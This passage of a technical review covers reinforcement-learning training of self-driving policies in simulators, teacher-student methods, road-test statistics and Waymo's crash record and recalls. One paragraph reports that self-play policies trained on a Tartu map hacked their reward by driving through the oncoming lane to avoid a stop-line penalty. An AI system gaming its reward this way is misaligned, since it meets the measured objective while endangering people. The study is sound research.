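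Generated video also gets less realistic as clips get longer. Xiaomi compared generated and real images using FID, a standard measure in which lower is better. For six cameras, FID was 19.6 in clips of 21 frames and 58.9 in clips of 211 frames. A policy that drives for longer in such a world therefore has to learn from less realistic images, although the physics is not necessarily worse.

Xiaomi tested six versions of a policy both in its simulator and on real roads. The versions ranked in the same order in both settings for dangerous lane changes and for late braking. The correlations were −0.88 and −0.84 respectively, presumably negative because one measure counts failures and the other counts successes. This is encouraging, but with only six versions, a correlation of 0.84 in magnitude is compatible with a true strength anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.98. The comparison also doesn't show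 whether the agreement holds after a policy has trained in the simulator and had the chance to exploit the simulator's errors.

### How the designs compare

| | Source of the scenes | Does traffic react? | Reward or other training signal | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RAD* | Gaussian splatting | No | Penalties for collisions and for leaving the human's path | 337 new splatted scenes | Collisions 22.9% → 8.9% |
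| *RAD-2* | Shifted bird's-eye-view grids | No | Closest approach to a collision, and progress | 512 new dangerous scenes in the same simulator | Collisions 53.3% → 23.4% |
| *AXE* | AlpaSim reconstructions | Not in the competition | Progress and alignment, minus penalties | No before-and-after test | None reported |
| *Lao Siji* | AlpaSim reconstructions | No | Corrected paths, no reward | 433 AlpaSim scenes | Score 0.766 → 0.907, front collisions unchanged |
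| *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* | Generated video | Follows supplied positions | Weighted sum of safety, progress and comfort | 1,000 scenes in the same world model | Collisions 1.2% → 0.4% |
| *CausalDrive* | Generated video, front camera only | Yes | Learned from the generated video | NAVSIM, open loop | PDM Score 88.1 → 90.7 |

The collision rates can't be compared between rows, because each team chose its own test scenes. RAD, for example, had collisions in 8.9% of its own test scenes but in 28.1% of those used for *RAD-2*'s second test. The only system with reacting traffic has no closed-loop test of its trained policy, so none of these experiments shows that training with reacting traffic makes a policy safer in such traffic.

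### Rendering errors and computing time

Poor images limit what a policy can practise. RAD ends a run once the car strays too far from the human's path, because the images usually become too noisy to learn from. The policy can therefore learn to correct a small drift but cannot practise recovering from a large one. Gao and colleagues also report that their scenes render pedestrians, unrecorded views and poor light less well, but they give no separate collision rate for pedestrians.

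Other errors come from the simulator's controls and traffic. When Lao Siji's plans went directly to AlpaSim's controller, the car spun in 32 of the 433 scenes. If a plan required harder braking than the car could manage, the controller steered sharply to try to follow the plan. The team also tried making the car stop and wait exactly as the human had, but this did not clearly help, partly because a car that set off slightly later than the human could be hit by a vehicle replaying its recorded movements.

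Computing time limits how much a policy can practise. Xiaomi's main network took 1.7 seconds on one graphics processor to generate two compressed frames for seven cameras, so the team divides the work among eight processors. *CausalDrive* produces 12.4 frames a second on one processor, but only for the front camera. Reconstructed scenes also take up storage, which NVIDIA puts at about 1.5 gigabytes per scene, or 1.5 terabytes for its full public set.

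In *AXE*, a complete run of reinforcement learning took eight high-end processors about 34.5 hours for 30,894 episodes, or roughly 32 processor-seconds per episode. In the first stage, the policy drove through each scene only 12 times, so it had little chance to sample actions that it rarely takes. Da Col and colleagues' reinforcement-learning experiment used 6.2 million episodes, about 200 times as many as the full *AXE* run.

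## Experiments that explore without camera images

Rendering images and running a large policy on them take up most of this computing time. A simulator that supplies only a map and the outlines of road users avoids most of that work. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), for example, up to 64 cars in a scene share one policy, which at first behaves randomly and crashes often, at almost no cost. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues built a simulator called GigaFlow at Apple, and report in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025) that driving in it costs under $5 per million kilometres. At that price, the 465,000 km of practice in the earlier calculation would cost less than $2.50.

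A policy trained this way can't drive from camera images, but it can serve as a privileged teacher. The teacher receives the map and the exact position of every road user, and a camera-based student learns from its actions. The student can then benefit from the teacher's millions of failures without repeating them.

### From Waymo's recordings to self-play

Early experiments without images trained the driving policy itself and involved no teacher. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, combined imitation and reinforcement learning at Waymo, using more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. Their policy maximises

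E[Σ γᵗ·R(s_t, a_t)] + λ·E[log π(a|s)]

The first term is the discounted reward from the policy's own driving in simulation. The second is the probability the policy gives to the human drivers' actions, weighted by λ. Imitation supplies the driving habits, so the reward covers only safety. It is zero until the car comes within a metre of another vehicle or the road edge, and then falls as the car gets closer.

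The team tested the policy on the 1% of scenes that a separate model rated most likely to go wrong. It collided or left the road in 2.6% of them, 38% less often than the best method that used imitation alone (4.2%). Across all test scenes, its failure rate was no better than that method's (2.8% against 2.5%), and it covered 88% of the human driver's distance, compared with 97% for the imitation method. Some of the gain in the hard scenes may therefore come from slower driving, though adding a small reward for progress increased the distance covered without much loss of safety.

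The other road users repeated their recorded movements, which also affected the results. Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures of each policy. A replayed vehicle ran into the car after the car had left the recorded path in 15 of the combined policy's failures, but in only six of the other policy's.

Peng and colleagues, also working with Waymo, pre-trained a model of everyone in a scene by imitation, then fine-tuned it with reinforcement learning in a separate stage. The reward at each step decreased with distance from the recorded path, and any collision lowered it further. On a benchmark of realistic traffic, the model's collision score rose from 0.67 to 0.88, where recorded traffic scores 1.

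The score of a smaller version of the model rose from 0.54 to 0.86 with the collision penalty and to 0.83 without it, so about nine-tenths of the improvement came from practising in closed loop with a reward for staying near the human path. A penalty five times as heavy brought the score back down to 0.83. Peng and colleagues suggest that collisions give a sparser and noisier signal than distance from the human path does.

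GigaFlow uses no human driving data. It trains a policy by self-play, in which copies of the same policy control all the road users and learn from one another's behaviour. Each copy receives its own random reward weights, so some drive cautiously while others run red lights. A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. Most of this driving is uneventful, so the algorithm discards up to 80% of the samples, choosing those whose outcomes were close to the value function's predictions. This reduces the share of ordinary samples, which Liu and Feng showed can slow learning.

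When all the cars in GigaFlow were set to drive safely, they travelled more than three million kilometres between incidents. That is more than three times the distance human drivers cover per police-reported crash, but the comparison is unfair because every simulated driver was a cautious copy of the same policy. In recorded scenes from nuPlan, where other software controlled the traffic, the policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes. The team judged nine of them unavoidable and attributed the other six to the behaviour of other road users.

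A driving policy trained only with copies of itself can learn conventions that other drivers don't follow. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained policies in a similar way on a map of Tartu, Estonia. They set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road, both controlled by the policy. The cars never collided, but in 59% of the encounters the car on the main road gave way, whereas a human driving it would expect the other car to wait. Hiding the stop line from the policy changed the outcome in only one encounter.

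The Tartu policies also learned to hack their reward. The simulator penalised a car for crossing the stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction, so some cars avoided the penalty by driving around the line through the oncoming lane. These policies had a tenth as many parameters as GigaFlow's and much less training, so they don't show how often a larger policy with more training would do this. *SPACeR* (2025) describes divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play policies on real roads.

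### How OPTED divides the work

OPTED, a method Da Col and colleagues published in September 2026, runs exploration in a simulator without images and uses rendered scenes only to teach the student.

The teacher starts from random parameters and learns by PPO from recorded traffic scenes. Its reward at each step is

r = I_lane·ΔRC + w_g·I_goal − w_c·I_coll − w_o·I_off

ΔRC is the additional share of the route completed, which counts only while the car is properly in its lane (I_lane = 1). The other terms add a small bonus for reaching a goal and subtract penalties for collisions and leaving the road. A penalty does not end the episode, so the teacher also learns to recover. After 22 million episodes, the teacher trains further on the kind of scenes the student will face, and its parameters are then frozen.

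The student is a camera-based policy that has already learned from human driving. Its training repeats three steps:

1. The student drives through reconstructed scenes in AlpaSim, including any mistakes it makes.
2. For each state the student reaches, a program puts the teacher in the same position in the simulator without images. The teacher drives on from there, which produces a target path.
3. The student learns to plan that path from its own camera images. The loss is Σ αₖ·‖wₖ − wₖ*‖₁, the weighted distance between the student's waypoints wₖ and the teacher's wₖ*.

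Suppose the student reacts half a second late to the cut-in and is now 12.5 metres behind the van. The teacher brakes at 1 m/s² or slightly more, and the student learns to brake equally hard when it receives the camera image from that position. This is DAgger with a learned teacher as the expert. Reinforcement learning trains the teacher, and the student's post-training is supervised.

### Results in AlpaSim

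Da Col and colleagues applied OPTED to two public models. LTFv6 receives camera images and the car's speed and acceleration. VaVAM, which builds on a video model, receives images from a single front camera but not the car's speed. The team trained only the part of each model that plans the path, using 1,669 scenes, and tested the models on 441 others.

The scene score is zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays too far from the human's path. Otherwise it depends on progress, and the car gets full marks if it completes at least 80% of the route. The table compares OPTED with two alternatives that had the same amount of training. One imitates the human recordings. The other, RoaD-recovery, lets the student drive but guides it back to the recorded path whenever it strays.

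| | Scene score | Distance per infraction | Scenes with an at-fault collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTFv6, before | 26.5 | 0.23 km | 10.2% |
| Imitation | 12.8 | 0.24 km | 26.0% |
| RoaD-recovery | 32.9 | 0.42 km | 17.1% |
| OPTED | 41.8 | 0.43 km | 23.4% |
| VaVAM, before | 3.9 | 0.08 km | 18.6% |
| Imitation | 25.2 | 0.18 km | 12.8% |
| RoaD-recovery | 30.7 | 0.22 km | 11.0% |
| OPTED | 37.1 | 0.25 km | 13.5% |

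OPTED has the best scene score for both models. For VaVAM, however, imitation also achieved about two-thirds of the gain, and it mainly got the model used to rendered images and the new roads. On the private scenes of the AlpaSim competition, OPTED raised VaVAM's score from 6.7 to 35.8 but LTFv6's only from 25.1 to 32.2.

Some of VaVAM's remaining problems came from AlpaSim's controller. When the model planned a path too slow for the car's speed on a fast road, the controller made the car swerve, as it had with Lao Siji. Limiting the combined braking and steering forces raised VaVAM's score from 37.1 to 50.6 without further training.

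### Collisions per scene and per kilometre

After OPTED, LTFv6 caused a collision in more than twice as many scenes as before. Da Col and colleagues explain that these figures do not account for distance driven, and that the distance between collisions is comparable to what it was before training.

The explanation is plausible because AlpaSim records distance and infractions only until the first failure. A car that leaves the road after 50 metres never reaches a van 100 metres further on. Suppose that in 100 scenes the untrained student covers an average of 60 metres and causes ten collisions, or one every 0.6 km. If the trained student averages 140 metres and causes 23 collisions, it also has one about every 0.6 km. It has more than twice as many collisions per scene because it stays on the road long enough to meet more traffic.

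Distance is the better denominator for estimating the risk of a journey, since a passenger wants to cover a certain distance. But an unchanged collision rate per kilometre would mean that LTFv6 was no better at avoiding other vehicles than before. Its improvement came from road departures, which nearly halved. The open-loop studies found a similar pattern.

Distance per infraction, which rose from 0.23 to 0.43 km, can also improve while driving becomes more dangerous. It counts a wheel over the road edge the same as a collision with a pedestrian, so a policy that left the road two fewer times but had one more serious collision would score better. RoaD-recovery gave LTFv6 almost the same distance per infraction as OPTED did, but with collisions in 17.1% of scenes, compared with 23.4% for OPTED. To choose between the two methods, a developer who cared most about collisions would need the distance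 per collision, which the study does not report.

### A thousandth of the practice

The episode counts in the earlier calculation come from a separate experiment that compares OPTED with direct reinforcement learning. The student receives exact positions, as the teacher does, which made it practical to run both methods to the end. OPTED needed 6,800 student episodes to reach 95% of the teacher's scene score, compared with 6.2 million for direct reinforcement learning. With rendered images, that would take about 14 hours instead of 17 months.

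The teacher's own practice adds to this, but took only about 24 hours on a single consumer graphics card, and one teacher can train any number of students.

| | Scene score | Distance per infraction |
|---|---|---|
| Student before | 68.2 | 0.25 km |
| Teacher | 93.3 | 3.17 km |
| Student after OPTED | 93.0 | 2.86 km |
| Student after direct reinforcement learning | 93.9 | 3.47 km |

The policy trained directly with reinforcement learning ended up driving about a fifth farther between infractions. The scene score barely reflects this because nearly all scenes already receive the maximum score. OPTED's student drove more like a human, with fewer abrupt changes in acceleration.

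The teacher that drove best did not train the best student. It had a memory of earlier moments and drove 3.74 km between infractions, but its student drove only 2.08 km. When a program puts such a teacher into the middle of the student's drive, the teacher has no memory of how the car got there. The student also can't copy decisions that depend on the past, because it acts only on the current moment.

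### Gigapixel and DriveZero

OPTED's students start from human driving. Two other methods train the student without any human paths to copy.

*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, published in June 2026, introduces Gigapixel, a simulator that draws a simplified view from the car, with boxes for vehicles, flat strips for lane lines and small spheres for traffic lights. One graphics processor can simulate 50,000 steps a second. A teacher policy first learns by self-play, as in GigaFlow. A student policy then controls every vehicle in the scene while the teacher labels the states they reach. In a test with a small network, this method reached a moderate driving score in about 3,000 times fewer steps than direct reinforcement learning from the same pictures.

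The student must then learn to drive from real images. The team redrew recorded scenes in Gigapixel's style to get pairs of real and simplified images. They froze the planning part of the network and trained the vision part to produce the same internal description from both images in a pair. In HUGSIM, the best version scored 38.5, compared with 35.7 for the same design trained on human driving. A simpler version that plans only one path improved much more, from 20.7 to 33.2.

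In HUGSIM's hardest scenes, where other vehicles try to cause a crash, the policy trained on human driving scored higher than the Gigapixel policy, 32.5 against 21.6. It tended to drive fast, which let it escape some of these vehicles, while the Gigapixel policy gave way and got stuck. But the policy trained on human driving crashed at an average speed of 5.27 metres per second, compared with 1.95 for the Gigapixel policy. The faster crashes have about seven times the energy, which a count of collisions doesn't measure.

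*DriveZero* (2026), from Xiaomi, uses recorded scenes as starting points but never trains on the human driver's path. A teacher policy learned by PPO from random parameters in 196,608 simulated worlds at once. It accumulated about 330 years of driving in 21 hours on 96 graphics processors. For each recorded moment, the teacher drives on from the recording car's position, and a student policy learns to plan the same path from the real images.

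| | OPTED | Gigapixel | DriveZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student starts from human driving | Yes | No | No |
| Images in training | Rendered reconstructions | Simplified drawings, then real images | Real images |
| States the teacher labels | Those the student reaches | Those the student reaches | Recorded ones |
| HUGSIM score | Not tested | 38.5 | 39.4 |

DriveZero takes the least compute to train the student because the student never has to drive during training. But, as in behaviour cloning, the student therefore gets no practice recovering from its own mistakes. Adding 237,000 simulated scenes that go beyond ordinary driving raised its HUGSIM score to 46.6, which suggests that a wider range of states helps a lot.

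On NAVSIM, DriveZero scored 94.8, the same as the human drivers, and 95.3 with the extra scenes, but it was less safe than they were. The human drivers scored 100 for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping a time margin, while DriveZero scored 99.0, 99.2 and 96.0. Its higher progress score, 93.1 against 87.5, offset these lower scores. DriveZero also chooses among 64 proposed paths with a network trained to predict the terms of the PDM Score, so the benchmark is not an independent check.

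A smaller version of the student scored 93.9 when trained on human paths and 93.6 when trained on the teacher's. The teacher became more useful when the team changed the destination. A recording of a human driving straight on can't show how to turn left there, but the teacher can demonstrate both. Using the teacher this way raised the score to 94.4.

*TerraTransfer++* (2026) also drops the recorded starting points. Its teacher learns by self-play on real maps, where a program places the vehicles and chooses their goals.

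### What the student can't see

All of these teachers receive information that the student has to infer from images, and sometimes the images don't contain it. Suppose a pedestrian is about to step out from behind one parked lorry in 50. The teacher is given the pedestrian's position, so it slows down at that lorry and drives normally past the other 49. The student's images look the same at all 50. OPTED's loss measures absolute distance from the teacher's path, so the student minimises it by keeping its speed every time, as the teacher does in most cases.

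Direct reinforcement learning would give a different result. Suppose the student loses 10 points for a collision and 0.05 points of progress for slowing down. If it keeps its speed, it loses an average of 0.2 points per lorry, so it learns to slow down for all of them, which the teacher never demonstrates because it never needs this caution.

*Scaling Self-Play* acknowledges that the student may be unable to recover the teacher's action when something blocks its view. Da Col and colleagues point to an earlier remedy called LEAD, which limits what the expert teaches to what the student can perceive. GigaFlow's designers hid some information from the policy and added noise to what it received. Sisask and colleagues gave their policies perfect information, which they call a fundamental limitation, and plan to add hidden objects and detection errors.

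It is unclear from the existing tests how much it matters that students can't see everything the teacher can. In AlpaSim, OPTED's teacher drove 0.78 km between infractions when the usual controller followed its paths, compared with 0.43 km and 0.25 km for its students. Some of this gap may come from what the students couldn't see, but they were also trained only briefly, with most of their parameters frozen. In the experiment without images, a student that planned waypoints had all of the teacher's information but still drove only 1.33 km, compared with the teacher's 3.17 km.

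### Whether the deployed policy still needs reinforcement learning

These results weaken the case for starting direct reinforcement learning on a camera-based policy right after imitation. If a teacher can bring the student to nearly the same level with a thousandth of the rendered practice, there is little reason to have the student learn to brake for a van by trial and error. However, the comparison may exaggerate the advantage, because it measures the practice needed to come close to the teacher's score, and direct reinforcement learning can be useful long before that. For example, *World Engine*'s policy improved after training on about 31,500 simulated frames.

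Direct training also has advantages that a better teacher can't fully replace. In the one experiment that ran both methods to the end, direct training finished with fewer infractions per kilometre. It can also teach caution about things the policy can't see and correct errors that the student learned from its teacher. A student could first learn general driving skills from the teacher, then use reinforcement learning to deal with hidden dangers and remaining failures. None of the three student methods includes this second stage. *Scaling Self-Play* names direct reinforcement learning from its simplified images as future work, because it would remove the difference between what teacher and student can see.

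Xiaomi avoided the problem in another way when it put its technology on real cars. It used a version of the teacher to drive them, which had learned by reinforcement learning and self-play from the company's own recordings. A real car has no exact list of positions, so separate software detected the other road users and built the map. The team included real detection results in the policy's training to prepare it for errors in this information. *DriveZero* describes a demonstration on a crowded city road but gives no crash or intervention rates.

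## Production tests, road tests and deployed fleets

Reports of road tests of policies trained in simulation rarely include failure rates. Xiaomi published none for its demonstration, and Nuro released only selected examples from its drives with CIMRL. *World Engine* is more informative because it gives results for the same production system both in simulation and on public roads.

### Huawei's driving system in simulation

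The system is Huawei's Advanced Driving System, which runs in more than a million cars and can drive from one address to another in cities and on motorways. The team pre-trained a policy for it by imitation on about 80,000 hours of driving from over 100 cities. As in the nuPlan experiment, the team then rebuilt and altered the scenes that this policy handled badly. It mixed 1 million generated clips with 5 million clips of ordinary driving for reinforcement learning, which took 15,000 processor-hours, compared with 40,000 for pre-training.

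The search for failures yielded a far smaller share of long-tail scenes than in the nuPlan experiment, where about one scene in ten qualified. This is expected with a stronger policy, and it means a developer must search more recordings for each useful failure as the policy improves.

The team tested the policy with hardware-in-the-loop simulation. Rendered sensor data go to the computer used in production cars, and the policy's decisions go back to the simulator. The simulation runs asynchronously, so simulated traffic keeps moving while the computer works. If the computer takes 0.2 seconds to process the images in the cut-in, the van gets a metre closer in that time. The nuPlan test left out this delay because its simulator paused until the policy finished.

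Each test case lasts about 20 seconds instead of four, so it can catch late collisions that the nuPlan test missed. The cases total more than 60 hours, or roughly 3,000 km.

The table compares the policy before and after post-training. The text of *World Engine* gives the reductions as percentages, without collision counts. The last column shows the calculated number of failures the original policy must have had for chance to be an unlikely explanation of the reduction. The calculation treats the two tests as independent samples and uses the usual 95% standard.

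| | Test cases | Reduction | Original failures needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare scenes: collisions with pedestrians and cyclists | 1,206 | 15.8% | about 230 |
| Rare scenes: collisions at intersections | 1,206 | 24.1% | about 110 |
| Rare cut-ins: collisions | 643 | 45.5% | about 28 |
| Rare cut-ins: short times to collision | 643 | 13.4% | about 250 |
| Common scenes: collisions with moving road users | 10,986 | 13.2% | about 400 |
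| Common scenes: collisions with static objects | 10,986 | 20.0% | about 170 |

A 45.5% fall in cut-in collisions could be a fall from 11 to 6, which could easily be due to chance, or from 110 to 60, which could not. The result would be convincing if the original policy had as few as 28 collisions, or 4% of the cases, which is plausible for scenes chosen for their difficulty. The result for pedestrians and cyclists is harder to trust, because it would be convincing only if the original policy had hit one of them in nearly a fifth of the cases, which is a lot for a system of this quality.

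The results are stronger than the last column suggests, for two reasons. Both policies presumably drove the same cases, so a case-by-case comparison could detect smaller changes. All six measures also improved, which would happen by chance only once in 64 tests if post-training had no effect and the measures were independent. They are not fully independent, since a cut-in that ends in a collision also has a short time to collision.

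The common scenes provide a closed-loop test of ordinary driving, which the nuPlan experiment lacked. If training had improved the policy's emergency reactions but weakened its everyday skills, it would probably have had more collisions in these 10,986 cases, but it had fewer. *World Engine* concludes that the safety gains did not reduce general driving performance. But all six measures count collisions or near-collisions, and a car could improve on every one of them by driving more slowly. The text gives no figure for progress in the production test, and in the nuPlan experiment the full method seems to have made the policy slower in the scenes it survived.

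The production test also doesn't show which part of the method helped. Unlike the nuPlan experiment, it compares the full method only with the policy before post-training, so some of the improvement could come from the extra training on 5 million ordinary clips.

### Two hundred kilometres in Shanghai

In the road test, the policy drove an AITO M9, a production car with Huawei's system, in development mode. Only a light control module came between the policy's planned path and the car's steering and brakes, so the test measured how the policy itself drove with little help from other safeguards.

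The car drove a 65 km route of motorways and elevated roads twice by day, and a 70 km route of town and residential roads once at night. At night it had to pass an obstruction in its lane, yield to a pedestrian in poor light and cross an intersection narrowed by roadworks. It completed all 200 km without a disengagement (a takeover by the safety driver).

The original policy needed one intervention, when a driver in the next lane began to merge without noticing the test car coming up from behind. The policy did not respond and even tried to accelerate, so the other driver had to abandon the lane change. In a similar situation, the post-trained policy recognised the cut-in early and adjusted its speed, and neither car had to swerve or brake hard. However, these were different encounters in live traffic, so the second may have been easier.

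The road test in *World Engine* is too short to show that the improvement carries over from simulation to real driving, although the paper presents it as evidence of this. If interventions occur at random at a constant rate, a policy that needs one every 67 km on average still has a 5% chance of completing 200 km without any. The post-trained policy needed none, which rules out, at 95% confidence, only rates higher than one per 67 km. For the residential route alone, where it drove 70 km without an intervention, the limit is one per 23 km. The original policy's single intervention is compatible with any rate from one per 36 km to one per 7,900 km.

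The comparison between the policies is equally weak. If both drove the same distance and were equally safe, a single intervention would have a 50% chance of happening under the original policy.

A moderate amount of driving could be enough for a convincing test. If every intervention happened with the original policy, six would be enough, because two equally safe policies would produce a split that uneven only 3% of the time. If the original policy needed one intervention per 200 km, that would take about 1,200 km with each policy. If post-training only halved the rate, the team would need about 9,000 km with each policy for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drove 30 km a day, with half the cars assigned to each policy, could cover that distance in less than two days.

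Besides covering enough distance, a road test has to account for the safety driver and the choice of roads. A safety driver who knows which policy is in control may give it more or less time to correct itself before intervening. *World Engine* acknowledges that the team couldn't check whether the pre-training data already included the test routes. The traffic on the day of the test could not have been in those data, as the paper points out, but the lanes and junctions could have been. Both policies had the same pre-training, so this would not favour either, but it could make both look better than they would on unfamiliar roads.

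The road test shows that the post-trained policy can drive a real car in ordinary Shanghai traffic. That matters because a policy that had learned to depend on rendered images might have failed within minutes.

### How far a car must drive to show fewer crashes

Interventions are only a proxy for the crashes developers want to prevent, and crashes that cause injuries are much rarer. In an earlier release of its safety data, Waymo put the rate for human drivers in its service areas at 3.97 injury crashes per million miles. On its safety page, Waymo gives a human rate of 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles. The US rate for fatal crashes is roughly one per 100 million miles, or 0.01 per million.

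These rates imply two distances. The first is how far a policy would have to drive without such a crash to show with 95% confidence that it crashes less often than people do. The second is how far each of two policies would have to drive to have an 80% chance of showing that one crashes half as often as the other, if the worse one crashes as often as people do.

| | Human rate per million miles | Miles without a crash, to show a lower rate than humans | Miles with each policy, to detect a halved rate |
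|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.97 | 750,000 | 11 million |
| Serious injury | 0.21 | 14 million | 220 million |
| Death | 0.01 | 300 million | 4.5 billion |

The post-trained policy drove 124 miles in the Shanghai test. Even for the most frequent kind of crash in the table, the shorter of the two distances is about 6,000 times that.

Because of these distances, developers rely on simulated collisions and interventions to compare versions of a policy. For the same reason, only a large fleet can provide direct evidence about injuries, and Waymo's fleet has now driven far enough to do so.

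### Waymo's simulated miles

In February 2026, Waymo (2026) announced the Waymo World Model, which generates simulated scenes for its driving system to drive through. Its cars had by then driven nearly 200 million miles without a driver, and the company reported that the system had also driven billions of miles in virtual worlds. It described the system as "mastering complex scenarios long before it encounters them on public roads".

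The model builds on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data (laser distance measurements) as well as camera images. Because the original videos covered much more than driving, the model can generate events that Waymo's cars have never recorded. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant on the road, and a flooded suburban street with floating furniture.

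Engineers can control a scene in three ways. They can change the car's actions, to see what would have happened if it had gone ahead instead of yielding. They can rearrange the road layout, the traffic lights and the other road users. They can also describe a change in words, such as a different time of day or different weather. The model can also turn ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded there.

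In principle, this removes *World Engine*'s dependence on recorded events. Waymo also reports that its model stays realistic on routes far from the original drive, where Gaussian splatting reconstructions break down.

The announcement describes what the model can generate but reports no change in collisions or any other safety result. It also does not specify how much of the policy's training takes place in these scenes, or whether that training uses reinforcement learning. Waymo calls the model a way to prepare its system for rare events and a more rigorous safety benchmark, but a simulator can serve as a benchmark without changing the policy.

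### Waymo's crash record

In September 2026 Waymo published its latest crash comparison, which covers more than 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas through June. Its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes, regardless of fault, than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That is 841 fewer crashes, which implies a total of about 185 instead of about 1,025. Because these numbers are large, the statistical uncertainty in the reduction is only about three percentage points in either direction.

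For crashes with a serious injury or worse, the reduction is 95%. At their rate of 0.21 per million miles, human drivers would have had about 57 such crashes, so Waymo's cars had about three. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%, which is still a large improvement. The record is still too short to show whether Waymo's cars also have fewer fatal crashes. Human drivers would have had about three fatal crashes over this distance, so even a record with none would fall just short of the 300 million miles in the table.

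An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, found a similar reduction in injuries. It compared about 50 million driverless miles with human driving in the same places. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer police-reportable crashes of all kinds. The second figure is based on 64 crashes and varies by city, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

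There is good evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same areas, but the reason is less clear. Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the comparison is between cars with expensive sensors and an average human fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers. They think it mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Their objection doesn't change how many injuries were avoided, but it matters to anyone who wants to credit a particular training method.

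These data can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Waymo compares human drivers with its whole system, which includes lidar, detailed maps, remote assistance and rules about where and when the cars may drive, as well as a policy whose training Waymo has only partly described. A fleet could have the same record with a policy that learned by imitation alone, if its sensors and safeguards were good enough.

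To measure how much reinforcement learning contributes, a company would have to run the policy with and without it in the same cars on the same roads. If post-training prevented 13% of injury crashes, the same proportion as for collisions with moving road users in *World Engine*'s common scenes, each version would have to drive more than a billion miles at Waymo's present crash rate for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A fleet that drives four million miles a week would need over ten years to drive that far with both.

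Crash counts also leave out dangerous behaviour that does not end in a crash. Several of Waymo's recalls in 2025 and 2026 concerned such behaviour.

### Floods, roadworks and repairs that did not hold

The recall over flooded roads covers every car in Waymo's fleet that could drive without a person at the wheel. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which contains Waymo's account, describes the 20 April event in San Antonio that led to the recall. An empty car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. The 40 miles per hour in press accounts was the road's speed limit, not the car's speed. The water swept the car into a creek, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WSOC-TV's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026). Another empty Waymo car had needed rescuing from high water in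 the same city on 4 April.

The system had therefore detected the danger but made the wrong decision. Better images of floods alone would not correct such an error. For a policy to learn to stop, the simulator must also calculate what deep water does to a car, or the reward must penalise entering it. If simulated water is only a picture on the road surface, a policy that drives through it still makes progress and earns full reward. The recall report doesn't explain how Waymo's system makes this decision, so this general difficulty with training in simulation may not have contributed to the accident.

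Waymo had shown its simulated flood about two months earlier, so being able to simulate a type of danger is not enough to prevent the corresponding failure on the road. The timing doesn't prove that Waymo's policy had trained in such scenes, or that such training failed. The simulation also showed standing water on a residential street, while the recall concerns roads with higher speed limits.

On the day of the accident, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads with a raised risk of flooding. This immediate remedy did not change how the car drives. Waymo was still developing a permanent repair when it filed the report in May.

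The recall over construction zones covers 3,871 vehicles and lists 13 events on three days. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into planned freeway construction zones, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way.

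Waymo says these entries happened because the system failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The second cause resembles a badly weighted reward, in which a small risk of one kind outweighs a larger risk of another, although the report doesn't describe how the system sets its priorities. Seven cars entered on a single day, which also shows how the same error can recur across a fleet that shares one policy.

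This time Waymo changed the software. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and made the car slow down when it might be in one. All the affected cars had the update by 29 June.

The problem returned on 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another Waymo tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on a San Francisco freeway. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned driverless Waymo cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard" because they kept entering zones with workers and equipment.

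Waymo then stopped using freeways throughout the United States. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes two further recalls that Waymo filed on 19 November. One concerns cars that enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving along it, and Waymo was still working on the remedy. The other concerns intersections where a police officer directs traffic by hand. Waymo filed that recall after a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's signal and something then briefly blocked the officer from view.

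Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events, so they would not have changed its crash comparison. A fleet can have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and still repeatedly drive into places where people are working on foot. A few dozen entries without a collision are far too few to estimate how often one would kill a worker, so the low crash rate doesn't show that this behaviour is safe.

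The school-bus recall of December 2025 also involved a wrong decision about something the system had recognised. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped or were stopping for a bus, then moved off while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. In all three cases, similar events followed a first remedy: further school-bus violations, the two cars in Atlanta's floodwater and the November freeway entries.

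Turning a handful of real failures into a general fix is hard, even with a powerful simulator. A method like *World Engine*'s could produce many versions of the 13 construction-zone events, but it would change only how traffic moves, leaving the cones and signs where they were. A policy could learn to stay out of those closures and still misread one where the cones are arranged differently. Waymo's World Model can change the layout of a scene, which should help if the engineers think of the right variations.

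The recalls show that failures still come to light on public roads despite extensive simulation. Simulation may have caught many others, but recall reports don't include failures that engineers found and repaired in simulation, and nobody outside the company can tell how many there were.

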